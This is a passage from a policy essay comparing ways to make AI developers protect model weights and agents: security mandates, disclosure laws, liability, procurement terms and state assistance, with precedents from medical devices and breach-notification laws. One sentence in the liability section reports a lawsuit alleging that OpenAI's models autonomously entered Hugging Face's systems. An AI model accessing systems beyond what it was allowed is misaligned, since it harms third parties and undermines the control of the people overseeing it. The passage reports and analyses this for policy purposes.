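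Congress has considered stronger measures. A September Senate draft would give AI firms a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A June House draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*). Neither had become law by early December.

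The state laws might not survive either. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If those challenges succeeded and Congress still had not acted, American developers would be left with market incentives, ordinary liability and any European requirements.

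### Which policy fixes which problem?

Governments can do more than write security standards, and the best choice depends on why a firm is doing too little.

| Policy | Problem it addresses | Where it should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | The firm bears too little of the loss | Weights |
| Incident disclosure | Customers and investors never learn of the failure | Both, if the firm notices the failure |
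| Liability | Victims pay for harm the firm could have prevented | Agents |
| Government purchasing terms | Few customers ask for strong protection | Weights |
| Direct state help | No firm can stop a leading state by itself | Weights |

### Would a required level of security work?

American rules on medical devices are a useful precedent, because the government started with advice and later made security compulsory. St. Jude Medical, a pacemaker manufacturer, commissioned an outside assessment in 2014 that found security weaknesses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later wrote that the company had not properly accounted for the findings. In 2016 researchers gave details of flaws in St. Jude's devices to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, which bet against the company's shares and then published the details. The FDA approved a software fix for about 465,000 American pacemakers in 2017.

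The market produced some pressure here, but only because an investor could profit from embarrassing the company. To do the same with AI weights, an investor would have to find flaws in private servers, which is usually a crime without the owner's permission.

Since March 2023, makers of new medical devices that can connect to the internet have had to give the FDA "reasonable assurance" that the devices are secure. They also need a plan for handling new flaws and a list of the software in each device. The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a device that falls short, which is a much stronger threat than a $1 million fine.

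No good study has yet shown that this law made patients safer. GAO reported in December 2023 that attackers had not commonly used flaws in medical devices to get into hospitals' systems, so there may have been little harm to prevent. The law also leaves out older devices unless the maker applies for a new approval. As with UN R155 for cars, the clearest change is to what a company must do before it can sell a product.

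The FDA's approach partly answers the objection that rules quickly become outdated. The law requires only reasonable assurance, and the agency explains in guidance what that means. It revised the guidance in June 2025, 21 months after the previous version, without waiting for Congress. The 10^26 threshold in the state AI laws is harder to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

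Another objection is that companies will concentrate on passing the inspection instead of stopping thieves. This is a real danger when an audit compares a company's conduct with its own plan. A regulator could reduce it by testing a company's security as well as reviewing its documents. For instance, a developer could store a worthless file with the same size and protections as its weights, and a team of experts could try to steal it. Such a test would be hard to pass with paperwork alone, though passing it would not prove that the developer could stop a foreign intelligence agency.

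Audits can create a security risk too, because a detailed report on a company's defences would help a thief. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises without taking notes, and remove sensitive details from the published version.

A standard may also favour large firms. The states address this by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million from most of the duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up with billions from investors and almost no customers could train a frontier model without having to publish a plan for protecting it. For weights, a threshold based only on the model's capabilities would make more sense, perhaps with public money to help smaller developers comply.

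Voluntary schemes can also favour large firms. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the White House's unpublished rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A published mandate would at least let a new company find out what the government expects.

Finally, a developer might move its headquarters abroad, but that would not help it much, because New York's law covers models deployed in the state and the EU's covers models sold in Europe. The developer could also stop selling in Europe, as Porsche did with the petrol Macan. Europeans would then lose the model, but its weights, probably stored in an American data centre, would be no safer from theft. A rule in the country where the weights are stored would therefore be more effective.

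### Would disclosure bring market pressure back?

If markets fail because thefts stay secret, requiring companies to disclose them seems an obvious remedy. California's breach-notification law began requiring this for personal data in 2003, and other states adopted similar laws at different times. Researchers could therefore compare changes in identity theft between states that had a law and states that did not yet have one.

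Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. They used reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Many victims also never report identity theft or learn how it happened, so the laws' true effect is uncertain and was probably modest.

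Notification can reduce identity theft in two ways. Companies may protect data better to avoid embarrassment, and customers who receive a letter can watch their accounts or freeze their credit. The second barely applies to model weights, because the public can do little after learning that a foreign state has a copy of a model. But governments could prepare for the model's misuse, and other developers could check for the same intruder.

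The first way could matter more than it did for personal data, because a developer would lose much more from a stolen model than a shop would from a stolen customer list. In the earlier example, the $1 billion programme pays for itself once at least two-thirds of thefts become public. A disclosure law might achieve that, but only if the company detects most thefts. If it detects half, the programme is worth just $750 million to the company, even if it discloses every theft it finds. A disclosure law could also discourage companies from looking for intruders, unless a security standard requires them to look.

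The American AI laws require much less than this. Under all three, a developer must report the theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury" or leads to some other catastrophic harm. If a spy agency quietly copied a model, the developer would probably not have to report it. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Smaller frontier developers have to report too, but the laws provide fines only for large ones.

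The reports are also exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymous, combined summaries. Keeping the details secret makes sense while a company repairs a weakness, but customers and investors can't punish a company without knowing which one it is. The reports therefore mainly inform the government and do little to restore market pressure.

The EU's code of practice is stricter about what companies must report. Its signatories must tell the Commission about a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. In the United States, securities law may offer the best chance of public disclosure. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack once they judge it to be material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can delay disclosure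 for reasons of national security, and would likely do so if a foreign state had stolen a frontier model.

### Who can sue?

Liability works better for AI agents than for model weights, because the victim of a bad payment or a break-in usually knows something has happened. OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs argue OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously. If they win, developers will have to take more account of harm to people who have no contract with them.

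The state AI laws do not let victims sue for violations, but victims keep any rights they have under other laws. An EU directive goes further by treating software as a product for liability purposes, and it applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a company can be liable for a defect even if a hacker exploited it. But it compensates individuals for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so the furniture maker could not use it to recover a business loss.

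Trade-secret law gives developers a smaller incentive to guard weights. Under American law, a company can sue a thief only if it took reasonable measures to keep the secret. The threat of a lawsuit helps deter a competitor with an office in California, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign spy agency.

### Could the government pay for better security?

Government agencies could refuse to use a model for sensitive work unless its developer met a high security standard, such as RAND's SL4. This would give developers a market incentive to provide protection that ordinary customers don't ask for, and agencies could change the requirement with each contract. It would also avoid some of the legal disputes over regulation, since a developer that disliked the terms could turn down the work.

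American defence contracts already include cybersecurity terms, and a contractor that lies about meeting them may have to pay up to three times the government's loss. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance. A former employee brought the case and received part of the money. Such rewards give insiders a reason to report poor security, which could be valuable in AI companies because outsiders see so little of their security practices.

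Purchasing terms work only if the contract is profitable enough to justify meeting them. In the weights example, a government contract would have to bring the developer more than $625 million in profit to make the security programme worthwhile. The government must also be a reliable customer, and its dispute with Anthropic makes that less believable.

Other help could reduce the cost of security directly. The June executive order sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and tells prosecutors to prioritise crimes committed with AI, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the order also states a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft. But most of these measures would help other organisations defend themselves against hackers who use AI, and would do much less to keep spies out of AI companies.

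CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns organisations when it learns that ransomware criminals are already inside their networks. It sent more than 1,200 of these warnings in 2023. They are a useful model for warning AI developers, because an intelligence agency might see a foreign state preparing to attack a developer long before the developer could. The June House draft would also extend a 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits to encourage them to share information about threats.

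State help, like the loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover, could lead a company to spend less of its own money on security. The government could avoid this by offering classified warnings or research funding only to developers that meet a minimum standard.

### Which objections are really about releasing weights?

A law against careless storage would not stop a developer from publishing its weights on purpose. The state laws protect only "unreleased" weights, so a developer's duty to guard a model's weights ends when it releases them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the federal testing scheme would also exempt lower-cost open models.

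Requiring companies to secure the weights they decide to keep secret would not stop them from publishing other weights. It therefore avoids a common objection to AI security mandates, which is that researchers and small companies benefit from models they can download and change, and that restricting release would make them depend on a few large developers. The objection is a serious one against a law requiring a licence to publish weights.

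The same is true of the main free-speech objection. In the 1990s, the American government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this requirement violated his freedom of speech. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Whether it also protects model weights is unsettled, since people cannot read billions of numbers the way they read source code. A law requiring a licence to publish weights would raise this question immediately, whereas a rule requiring encryption and guards would not restrict anyone's speech.

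Free speech protections could still limit disclosure requirements. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI developer might make a similar argument against having to publish its framework. The argument seems weaker against a requirement to give a factual account of how a company protects its servers, and a requirement to report confidentially to a regulator would be even easier to defend.

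The worries about outdated rules, paperwork and costs for small firms apply to both kinds of law. Foreign competition is a stronger objection to restricting release, because anyone can download a model that a Chinese developer publishes, whatever American law requires. The availability of such a model also makes guarding a similar American one less valuable. The EU's code accounts for this by exempting a model from its security measures if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.
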